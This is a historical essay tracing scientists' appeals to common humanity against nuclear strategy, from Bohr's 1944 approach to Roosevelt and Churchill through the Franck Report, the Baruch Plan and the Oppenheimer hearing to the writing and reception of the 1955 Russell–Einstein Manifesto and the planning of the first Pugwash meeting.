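# Pugwash and scientists' appeals to common humanity against national nuclear strategy

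## What had scientists asked of governments before 1955?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings at which scientists discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. They are named after the village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. The meetings grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and nine other signatories asked governments and peoples to see themselves as members of one species, rather than as citizens of rival states, when thinking about nuclear weapons. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, their first secretary-general.

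Russell and Einstein appealed to common humanity, arguing that the survival of the human species comes before the interests of any state or bloc. Governments have more often treated the same danger as a question of one state's security, advantage or survival. These two views had already clashed several times before 1955. From 1944, physicists who had worked or advised on the atomic bomb made versions of the appeal to presidents, ministers and the United Nations, mostly in secret papers.

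### The basic terms

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, so a state that relies on it has to keep nuclear weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that states keep, whereas disarmament means reducing weapons towards abolition. Someone who believes in deterrence can consistently support arms control, since a limit may make the mutual threat more stable, but cannot support abolishing nuclear weapons without giving up that belief.

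In the study of international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Its theorists treat it as a speech act, which E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes as words that do something, as a bet or a promise does. A minister who persuades an audience that the nation's survival is at stake can obtain secrecy, money and powers that ordinary politics would refuse. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two of those theorists, extended the idea to threats against something larger than a state, such as humanity, and called this macrosecuritization. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains that their school had concentrated on states and similar groups because such groups easily cast one another as threats, and because anyone who speaks for the whole world has trouble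 finding an audience. A president who warns of a danger to the nation has a cabinet and a legislature to act on the warning, but nobody holds an equivalent office for humanity.

In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether it was making all appropriate progress towards the national goal of "the common defense and security". Two of them, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, answered in an annex to the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) that the very existence of the hydrogen bomb would be "a danger to humanity as a whole".

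### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the joint American and British bomb project had progressed. He then went to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its wartime director, recalled in lectures printed by The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr's first serious question there was "Is it really big enough?" Bohr was already thinking about the peace, and he expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and an arms race to follow.

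Bohr set out his remedy in a July 1944 memorandum for President Roosevelt, which his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes at length. He reasoned that any American and British lead would be temporary because researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive material. A short advantage might therefore leave behind "a perpetual menace to human security". Only a universal agreement could prevent a competition to build bombs, and no country could trust such an agreement unless it could see into the others' industry and military preparations. No government would allow this without a guarantee of common security in return. The offer also had to come early. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, Bohr added that if the western allies waited until rivals were well advanced on their own bombs, the offer would look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

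His request to the two leaders was modest by comparison. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk privately to Stalin about the future before the bomb was ready. He also suggested that scientists who knew one another across borders could make the first, non-committal contact, which is close to what Pugwash would do thirteen years later.

Churchill met Bohr in the spring of 1944 but began bickering with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing in August. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short record of their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Tube Alloys was the British code name for the project). They rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed", noted that the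 bomb might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood the proposal, since Bohr had wanted a confidential talk with Stalin, not a public announcement.

Churchill went further than the record, angrily telling Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, traces the remark mainly to the idea that western and Soviet scientists might prepare the ground for governments. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, defended Bohr to the president. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records that officials had carefully satisfied themselves of Bohr's discretion and that he had declined an invitation to Russia. The suspicion faded, but Bohr never met Roosevelt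 again.

It is hard to know whether Stalin would have responded to the approach Bohr wanted. According to von Hippel, Stalin had begun a nuclear programme in 1943 based on intelligence about the American and British one, so secrecy was protecting less than Churchill supposed. This also somewhat weakens Bohr's case, because he had hoped to reach the Soviet government before it was committed to a race.

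### The Franck Report, June 1945

A year later the request came from inside the bomb project. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had designed the reactors that made plutonium, a committee of seven under the refugee physicist James Franck wrote a secret report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the text. The seven signed the report on 11 June, ten days after Stimson's advisers on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, had concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017).

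Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, considered the ways the United States might try to protect itself alone and rejected each. Secrecy would last a few years at most, because foreign physicists knew the basic facts. No country could monopolize the world's uranium. Greater industrial strength would produce more and bigger bombs but would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, and an enemy who feared falling behind would be strongly tempted to strike first. They estimated that within about ten years, ten tons of atomic explosives might destroy an area of 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, the country would therefore have to scatter its industry and population until no area of that size was worth attacking, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

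The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement to control nuclear weapons. After a demonstration, the United States might still use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

So far this is mostly Bohr's argument, applied to an urgent decision. But Franck and colleagues also gave an argument for readers who thought international control hopeless. If a race was bound to come, the United States should delay its start, and hold back even the demonstration, so that it could build a larger stockpile before others joined in. A general with no concern for the rest of humanity could have accepted that reasoning. Franck and colleagues presumably thought their readers in the War Department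 might need it, so the report includes both arguments.

The Interim Committee asked four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing a city. They replied that they could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". Von Hippel points out that neither the question nor the reply addressed the Franck Report's main concern, which was the lesson Soviet leaders would draw from a secret decision and a surprise attack. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the Soviet programme a top priority. Szilard followed the report with a petition to President Truman, which more than 70 project scientists signed. Negin (2023) records in *Scientists and Arms Control from Oppenheimer to Today* that the petition never reached Truman. Project officials inked out sentences in every copy of the Franck Report.

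### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan, 1946

For a few months after the war, scientists had a government that wanted a plan for international control, which Bohr and Franck had lacked. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired a committee to produce the plan, and the committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. Oppenheimer was their physicist, and the other four largely followed him.

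The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or directly manage the mines, materials and plants from which anyone could make a bomb. The consultants did not want inspectors policing national industries because they thought an authority confined to enforcement would fall behind technically and fail to recognise threats, a point that historians at Los Alamos National Laboratory stress. They deliberately said nothing about punishment, so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr still found the report unsatisfactory because it did not put the abolition of secrecy squarely at its centre.

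Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to several presidents, to present the American position at the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch took over most of the consultants' scheme and made one major change. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no Security Council member could veto. The United States would give up its weapons in stages, each only after the corresponding stage of control was working. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a convention banning nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards.

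Soviet officials gave several reasons for refusing. They would not surrender the veto, their main protection in an organisation where most members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. They also argued that fair negotiation was impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Bohr had predicted this objection in March 1945, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* summarises it. In private, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its policies without any outside control.

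Stalin's papers suggest that he may not have wanted an agreement on international control of atomic energy. In the autumn of 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* interprets this as an effort to deny the Americans a political gain. It does not conclude that Stalin necessarily wanted an agreement, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

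If that is right, Baruch's penalties gave Soviet diplomats a good argument but did not decide the outcome, and the gentler Acheson–Lilienthal version would have failed too. American officials were no more flexible. They disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the scheme as a whole, and they would not give up their atomic deterrent without adequate controls while Soviet troops were in Europe. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council and was dead within weeks. The political scientist Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023), who studied why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity, found that the decisive factor was whether the great powers were in agreement or were rivals, as they were in 1946.

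The episode is also an early, partial example of absorption, in which a government recruits scientists or adopts their language or proposals in ways that serve its own strategy. Scholars still dispute whether something similar later happened to Pugwash.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949

The failure at the United Nations also changed how some scientists thought. They came to believe that the United States had to make nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union, even while it went on seeking international control. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* discusses a 1962 book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who called this position "finite containment" and placed Oppenheimer in it. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, belonged to what Gilpin called the "infinite containment" school. Its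 members held that the arms race would go on until the political quarrel behind it was settled, so restraint over any one weapon would achieve nothing.

The two groups clashed after the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. Teller's bomb, then known as the Super, would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Since deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more of it, the explosion has no natural upper limit. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October to consider an all-out effort to build it. The members thought an energetic programme had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight present advised against it.

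They split over how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" because the dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and asked the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The two argued that such a pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

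This was the plainest appeal to common humanity that American government advisers had yet made, but it covered only one weapon, the Super. In the same report the committee recommended studies on expanding production of nuclear explosive and more work on battlefield atomic weapons. Both annexes also relied on deterrence, on the grounds that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to answer Soviet leaders if they built or used a Super.

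In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The committee's majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would build a Super within a decade, but Soviet scientists exploded their first thermonuclear device in August 1953. The physicist Herbert York nevertheless argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the committee's report was declassified, that its advice had been basically correct.

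That June Bohr, who held no official position, wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for "an open world" in which every country had free access to information about every other, including military preparations. He had pressed his idea on American statesmen again in 1946 and 1948 without result. He thought the offer worth making even if others refused it, because a government that turned it down would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. No government made the offer, and within three weeks there was war in Korea. Soviet physicists did not get a Russian text of the letter until October 1985, when their main review journal published it with an introduction, *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985).

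### The Oppenheimer hearing, 1954

Oppenheimer's advice of 1949 was later used as evidence against him. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance, which gave him access to the secret information he needed to advise on weapons. A three-man board heard the case the following spring. Roger Robb, the lawyer presenting the case against him, read out the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced, and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer answered, in the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Teller testified against him. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against restoring the clearance.

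It is debatable how much Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb influenced that verdict. The commissioners' formal grounds were his character and his past associations with Communists. The physicist Dylan Spaulding, interviewed by Negin, calls his opposition to the bomb a major factor. It was not enough by itself, since Fermi, Rabi and Conant had signed the same advice and none of them faced a hearing. All three testified for Oppenheimer. Conant described his own view of the Russian menace as "thoroughly anti-Soviet". Rabi objected plainly to the whole proceeding in the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him period".

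Other scientists could learn from this that a confidential opinion, given at a government's own request, might later count against the adviser, and that the risk was greatest for anyone with a left-wing past. Advisers also had little means of reply, because their advice was secret and they could not take their case to the public. Campaigning from outside government was not much safer. After Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, scientists who argued for agreements with Soviet leaders came under heavy surveillance, von Hippel writes. The FBI expanded its files on the Federation of American Scientists, which younger veterans of the bomb project had founded to argue for international control, and the organisation declined until 1970.

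## What does the Russell–Einstein Manifesto argue, and how was it written?

The hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance opened on 12 April 1954. The next evening, Bertrand Russell met Joseph Rotblat on a BBC television programme about the hydrogen bomb. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds, now taught physics at a London medical school and studied the effects of radiation on the body. Unlike Oppenheimer, he had no clearance to lose. He would soon work out an American secret from the contamination on a fishing boat.

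### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion produced fallout, radioactive dust that the wind carries before it settles. Spaulding (2025) writes in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* that it fell on more than 10,000 Marshall Islanders. It also fell on a Japanese boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its crew of 23. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died later that year.

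The BBC asked Rotblat to explain the physics. He recalled in a lecture that he followed the official account of a two-stage bomb (Rotblat 1998, *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*). In the first stage, an ordinary fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, produced enough heat to make light atoms fuse in the second. Most of the fallout from a nuclear weapon comes from fission, so on this account the new bomb had a thousand times the blast and heat of the old one but hardly more radioactivity. People called it a "clean" bomb.

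A few months later Rotblat met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist who had measured the radioactivity on the boat. His figures were far too high for a clean bomb. Rotblat gradually concluded that the bomb must have had a third stage, made of uranium-238. This common form of uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but the fast neutrons released by fusion split it. That extra fission had increased the radioactivity by nearly the same factor as the blast.

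Rotblat felt he had misinformed the public. When the US Atomic Energy Commission issued a statement implying that fallout from tests was harmless, he decided to publish his paper, although the British government tried to stop him. It came out in March 1955 after a delay, and the press covered it widely. The worry about testing that followed added to the pressure for the 1963 test ban.

### From a Christmas broadcast to a manifesto

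Rotblat had kept Russell informed of his detective work, and Russell wanted to warn the public. According to Hill and Butcher's *Joseph Rotblat* (2011), the BBC suggested that he debate nuclear weapons with a popular footballer. Russell refused and instead gave a talk alone, "Man's Peril", on 23 December 1954, which six to seven million people heard. In it he suggested that neutral states might appoint a commission to report on the effects of a war with hydrogen bombs.

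Two of the letters that followed came from scientists with plans of their own. The German physicist Max Born wrote on 21 January and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie ten days later. Joliot-Curie, a Communist, was president of both the World Federation of Scientific Workers and the World Peace Council, which in 1950 had run a worldwide petition for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons. He asked Russell to support an international conference of scientists that would prepare a statement.

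Russell preferred a declaration by a few eminent men. Andrew Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, suggests that he feared too few western scientists would attend a congress run by Joliot-Curie's federation, which had a reputation for following the Soviet line. Russell had at first doubted that any such statement would count in the Soviet Union "unless signed only by Communists and Fellow Travellers" (sympathisers who had not joined the party). He soon decided that the signatories should have nothing in common politically. If a French Communist and an American conservative both signed it, readers could not easily dismiss it as propaganda.

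On 11 February Russell wrote to Einstein, who replied within a week that he agreed with every word. Einstein thought "politically tinged people like Joliot" could sign if others from the opposite side offset them. Russell then drafted the statement by heavily correcting a typed copy of "Man's Peril". The paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons and the call for a conference of scientists were both insertions. Hill and Butcher report that Russell accepted the call only reluctantly, to keep Joliot-Curie's support. It led to the first meeting at Pugwash two years later.

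Russell sent the text to Einstein on 5 April with a list of fifteen people he hoped would sign. In a letter dated 11 April, now in the archive at McMaster University, Einstein replied, "I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement." He died on 18 April. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and thought the plan had collapsed, but Einstein's letter was waiting at his hotel.

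After Einstein died, nobody could alter the text he had approved. This caused trouble when Joliot-Curie wrote shortly before the launch that he feared he could not sign it after all. He was too ill to travel, so his deputy, Pierre Biquard, came to London, arriving at half past eleven on the night before the press conference, and argued with Russell until after midnight. Russell proposed to leave the text alone, put Joliot-Curie's objections in footnotes and read them out with the rest. He had already decided to handle an objection by the American geneticist Hermann Muller this way. Biquard agreed and signed on Joliot-Curie's behalf.

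The footnotes show what each side worried about conceding. Joliot-Curie wanted the manifesto's question about renouncing war to specify war as a means of settling differences between states, which would leave out revolutions and civil wars. He also wanted any limits on sovereignty to be agreed by all and in everyone's interest. Muller insisted that a general reduction of armaments had to be balanced. This closely followed the western position in the disarmament talks of the time. The Soviet Union proposed that each great power cut its forces by a third, but western governments wanted balanced cuts because they had fewer soldiers.

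Russell launched the statement on Saturday 9 July 1955 at Caxton Hall in London. He had booked a small room, expecting little interest, but ended up in the largest. He asked Rotblat to take the chair because Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the atomic bomb and could answer technical questions. Hundreds of supportive letters and cables arrived from many countries, but *The New York Times* ran an analysis by its science reporter, William Laurence, under a headline describing the warning as old and omitting much. Butcher includes the article in her reading list on the history of Pugwash.

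### Who signed and who did not

Four of the eleven signatories lived in the United States: Einstein, Muller, the physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist Linus Pauling. Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell lived in Britain. Born lived in Germany, Joliot-Curie in France, the physicist Hideki Yukawa in Japan and the physicist Leopold Infeld in Poland. All except Infeld and Rotblat had won Nobel Prizes. In the rush, Russell accidentally left Born's name off the first release. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, calls the manifesto the first joint declaration against nuclear war by Communist and non-Communist scientists.

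Even so, Infeld was the only signatory from a Communist country. Only five of the fifteen people on Russell's April list signed: Born, Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Powell and Yukawa. The ten who did not sign include Li Sze Kuang of China, Homi Bhabha of India and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who had advised his country's delegation in the talks on the Baruch Plan. Niels Bohr did not sign either, although he had been making a similar case to governments since 1944, nor did the chemists Otto Hahn and Harold Urey. Urey had been vice-chairman of Einstein's own committee of scientists against nuclear weapons, so he is unlikely to have stayed out for lack of concern.

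Rotblat wrote that the Soviet, Chinese and Indian invitees did not sign "for various reasons", and he did not claim that the Soviet and Chinese governments had forbidden it. Some of the western scientists who declined were openly sceptical. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* counts them among the people who could not see, or did not wish to see, how the struggle between Communism and its opponents could be overcome by such an appeal.

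### The argument

The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) warned that the public still thought of nuclear war as the loss of cities. Even if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover in a few centuries, so the manifesto called the loss of cities "one of the minor disasters". Fallout was worse, because nobody knew how far it would spread. A country could now build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race".

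The signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto worded their warning cautiously, writing that no expert would call the worst outcome certain and none could rule it out. They thought a real possibility was enough to justify the warning, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. They added that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

Sceptics in 1955 could have doubted Russell's warning because he had made similar ones before. In 1930 he and Einstein both signed a statement that a new war would annihilate a large part of the population by fire, poison gas and chemicals. In 1936 Russell argued against fighting Germany, partly because he expected bombing and gas to wreck civilisation within days. He admitted in 1941 that he had overestimated the damage. But in 1955 he had better evidence, because the Bravo test had already poisoned people far outside the target area. Later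 research has also found other ways for the harm to spread. Spaulding cites studies in which even a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan disrupts the climate enough to cut China's farm output by up to 21 per cent over four years. This falls far short of extinction, but it supports the claim that a nuclear war would ruin countries that took no part in it.

The manifesto argues that war can no longer give either side what it wants if both would be ruined, so people should stop asking how their own group can win and ask how to prevent a war that would be "disastrous to all parties". Russell thought the real novelty of the bomb was that it would ruin both sides. In an unpublished paper he said he had little sympathy with those who found it more wicked than earlier weapons, since warfare "has always been as wicked as people knew how to make it". Here he differed from Fermi and Rabi,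 who had condemned the hydrogen bomb as evil in itself, and his argument did not depend on that judgement.

Russell thought it was illusory to hope that the bombs could be banned without abolishing war. He argued that both sides would start building bombs as soon as war broke out, because if only one did so, it "would inevitably be victorious". This is consistent with the claim that nobody can win a nuclear war if that claim applies only when both sides have the bomb.

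Still, it is a prediction about politics, and there was some evidence against it. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's forces. Russell could have answered that gas would not have decided that war, while hydrogen bombs would decide a future one. I think that answer makes the collapse of a ban likely, though not inevitable.

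The manifesto therefore calls for the abolition of war itself: "Shall we put an end to the human race; or shall mankind renounce war?" This would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", which the manifesto does not specify. Russell had advocated for decades a world government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapons. He left this out of the text, probably out of necessity, since pro-Soviet groups regarded supporters of world government as stooges of the United States and Joliot-Curie would have been unlikely to sign. The manifesto therefore does not explain who would settle disputes once war was abolished, or what would happen to a state that refused to accept a settlement.

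The manifesto appeals to common humanity because people will not give up war while they see it only as a contest between their side and the other. The signatories spoke "as human beings, members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", and asked readers to set their political feelings aside, if they could, and see themselves the same way. They also saw a weakness in this appeal, writing that "mankind" feels vague and abstract and that people hardly realise the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren.

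So the argument depends on self-interest at least as much as on concern for the species. A person can dislike the other side and believe it is wrong, yet still conclude that a war would kill his own family. "Most of us are not neutral in feeling," the signatories admitted. A nationalist could accept every step if he believed that his own country could not escape the destruction. This made the argument easier to accept, but anyone who thought his country could win, or could frighten the other side without fighting, had no reason to be persuaded.

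### What the signatories wanted people to do

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto asked scientists to meet, assess the dangers of the new weapons and discuss a resolution. This was its most practical request and the one with the clearest result.

The manifesto warned of universal death, but its resolution only urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes by peaceful means. It did not call on them to disarm or to stop testing. Russell was still reluctant to press for an end to tests, even though fallout from a test had prompted the manifesto.

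The manifesto called on the public to think differently and support the resolution. The historian Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, points out that the text says little about what ordinary people could do about the bomb. I think this is a fair criticism. Russell seems to have assumed that governments would change course once enough people understood the danger. He later found that assumption inadequate, since by the end of the 1950s he was campaigning for Britain to give up nuclear weapons on its own.

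The manifesto also supported agreements that fell short of abolishing war. It said that a treaty to give up nuclear weapons, together with wider cuts in armed forces, would not be a lasting solution. But it argued that any agreement between East and West would reduce tension, and that if each side believed the other had sincerely given up its hydrogen bombs, both would have less reason to fear a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The signatories would welcome such a treaty, though "only as a first step". Later supporters of arms control could quote this passage, although it concerned giving up the weapons, not merely limiting them.

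Russell's private view was further from abolition than the manifesto's. In December 1955, five months after the press conference and after talks between foreign ministers at Geneva had failed, he wrote that renouncing nuclear weapons would be a large military gain for the Soviet Union, which had more soldiers and was closer to western Europe. For the time being, he thought, "we owe the preservation of peace" to the existence of these weapons on both sides. Bone calls this endorsement of deterrence somewhat discordant, because Russell had shown less faith in deterrence during a radio discussion earlier that year. It is consistent with the manifesto if deterrence is a way to gain time, but readers of the manifesto could not have known that its principal author thought nuclear weapons were keeping the peace.

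### Russell's earlier threats against the Soviet Union

Eight years before the manifesto, Russell used much the same argument about human survival to recommend threatening the Soviet Union with war. He had been enthusiastic about the Baruch Plan and blamed the Soviet government for its failure. In April 1947 he told the House of Lords that if it would not agree to international control, the question would arise of "what degree of coercion it would be right and proper to apply".

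He set out the reasoning that year in a pamphlet, *Towards World Government*. He argued that mankind could not long survive unless great wars were prevented, and that only a single government with a monopoly of the worst weapons could prevent them. The first step was international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union was resisting. He thought that if diplomatic pressure failed, war would come sooner or later, and that it would be less destructive if it came soon. The victors should then create an international government.

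Einstein objected at the time. In November 1947 he offered to reprint a similar article by Russell if Russell made some changes. He thought the Soviet refusal understandable, because the Baruch Plan demanded immediate inspection of Soviet territory while the Americans would decide for themselves when to hand over their bombs. He warned that one paragraph of the article would increase the danger of a preventive war, and he did not want the United States cast as leader. Russell replied that the only hope for peace, "and that a slender one", lay in "frightening Russia". He had favoured appeasing Germany before 1939 and did not want to repeat that mistake.

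Scholars still argue about whether Russell advocated preventive war or only the threat of it. Blitz finds that he advocated it unconditionally in some private letters but never in public. One of those letters, written to Walter Marseille in May 1948, later became key evidence against him. Ten years after receiving it, Marseille published an article called "Not War, Not Peace: The Case Against Pugwash", and Russell wrote the reply.

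Blitz defends Russell as consistent. Russell called himself a relative pacifist, someone who thinks that very few wars are worth fighting, and he looked for whatever policy would prevent the worst war. In 1947 only the United States had the bomb, so a threat might have secured international control with bearable harm. After the Soviet test of 1949, and certainly once both sides had hydrogen bombs, the same threat might have led to the catastrophe he wanted to avoid. Bone accepts that Russell always wanted a world government but doubts that he changed so smoothly from a fierce critic of Communism to a campaigner against the bomb. He argues that the change was slow and uneven, took place after 1949, and was driven more by growing hostility to the United States than by any warmth towards Moscow.

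I find Blitz's defence mostly convincing as an account of Russell's logic, but it raises a problem for the manifesto. If the survival of the species justified threatening one bloc in 1947 and treating both alike in 1955, then the appeal to common humanity cannot settle policy without a judgement about who has the bombs and what they are likely to do with them. Russell had even defined aggression as any act of war that the international authority had not sanctioned, and Blitz notes that this would have excluded a war waged by an American-led alliance to impose international control. Russell also willingly helped his government in those years, in a mild case of absorption. The Foreign Office invited him to Berlin during the Soviet blockade to encourage people to hold out, and subsidised a series of anti-Communist booklets to which he contributed.

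### Did the appeal favour the side readier to submit?

Many of Russell's critics worried more about the people he now associated with than about his earlier threats. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, wrote to him that he was serving "as a weapon in the Communists' political war against the United States". Friends also warned him when he agreed to speak for the British Peace Committee, an affiliate of the World Peace Council. Russell answered that Communists would be using him no more than he was using them. He particularly wanted Communists to hear the idea that a great war could not serve anyone's interests.

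In 1958 Hook and Russell debated a harder version of the charge in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell had said that if the Soviet government refused every reasonable plan for disarmament, he would prefer the West to disarm alone, even if the result was Communist domination, because tyranny, unlike extinction, would eventually end. Hook replied that if Soviet leaders knew this in advance, they would need only to refuse every offer. He argued that they would push harder if they expected the West to give in, and the West might get a war as well as lose its freedom.

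Hook's argument is a serious objection to Russell's 1958 position, and I do not think Russell fully answered it. Russell could reasonably say that he was comparing two outcomes, not recommending a negotiating tactic. But a public figure who publishes that comparison also reveals part of the tactic.

It applies less well to the manifesto. The signatories asked both sides to acknowledge the same thing and did not ask either to disarm first. Around the same time, Russell wrote that he advocated neither appeasement nor any slackening of rearmament, because either might encourage Communist governments to attack. But the appeal was bound to have more effect in the West, where people could read it freely and put pressure on their governments. If western voters concluded that war was unthinkable and Soviet leaders did not, the Soviet Union would have gained from the manifesto, whatever Russell intended.

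Soviet leaders' beliefs were therefore crucial, and the leaders disagreed about what another world war would destroy. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that it would mean the end of world civilisation. Others insisted that it would destroy only capitalism. The dispute weakened Malenkov, and he resigned in February 1955, while Russell was writing to Einstein. The manifesto's main claim thus had an audience in Moscow, though Malenkov, who had stated it most plainly, was no longer prime minister. A Soviet signature would therefore have mattered a great deal, but Russell did not get one.

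### Could eleven men speak for humanity?

The eleven signatories were unelected, all men and mostly physicists, with an average age of 62. None came from Africa or Latin America, and only Yukawa came from Asia.

The signatories wrote that they were speaking "as human beings", not quite as representatives, on the grounds that the danger was the same for everyone and a person needs no mandate to warn of it. They also wrote that, as far as they had found, an expert's view of the danger depended only on how much he knew and not on his politics. This is why it mattered so much to Russell that the signatories had different politics. When a Communist and an anti-Communist reach the same conclusion, politics is less likely to explain it.

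This may not be strong evidence, because Russell chose people who were likely to agree, and ten of the fifteen on his first list did not sign. The claim about experts also looks too strong after the 1949 dispute over the hydrogen bomb, when Teller and Oppenheimer knew much the same physics and drew opposite conclusions, though they disagreed mainly about what to do and less about what the bomb could do. I think the signatories had good authority on fallout, but much less on whether treaties survive in wartime or whether states can give up war. The footnotes seem to support this, since Joliot-Curie and Muller objected to passages on war, sovereignty and disarmament but not to the physics.

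Born, with Hahn's help, had organised a separate appeal. Eighteen Nobel laureates issued it on 15 July 1955, six days after the press conference in London, on Mainau, an island in Lake Constance in Germany. Eventually 52 laureates signed it. The Mainau Declaration also called on all nations to renounce force, even as a last resort. Its signatories openly conceded that fear of the new weapons might be keeping the peace for the moment, a view similar to one Russell had kept to himself, but they thought it a delusion to rely on that fear for long.

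Born's group had nearly five times as many signatures as Russell's and far more prizes, but it made less of an impression. Blitz, drawing on the historian Lawrence Wittner, says this was because it included neither Communists nor Einstein.

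## How did Pugwash work, and how free were its scientists from their governments?

The meeting of scientists that the Russell–Einstein Manifesto called for took two years to arrange. Russell and Joliot-Curie began planning it in late 1955 with Rotblat, Powell and Eric Burhop, an Australian physicist in London who was a senior figure in Joliot-Curie's World Federation of Scientific Workers. They planned to hold it in New Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis forced them to cancel. Russell then returned to an offer he had passed over in 1955 from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist who had made a fortune in American steel and railways. Eaton was willing to pay for a meeting at Pugwash, the village where he was born. He already invited academics, journalists and businessmen to discussions at his house there, which he called Thinkers' Lodge.

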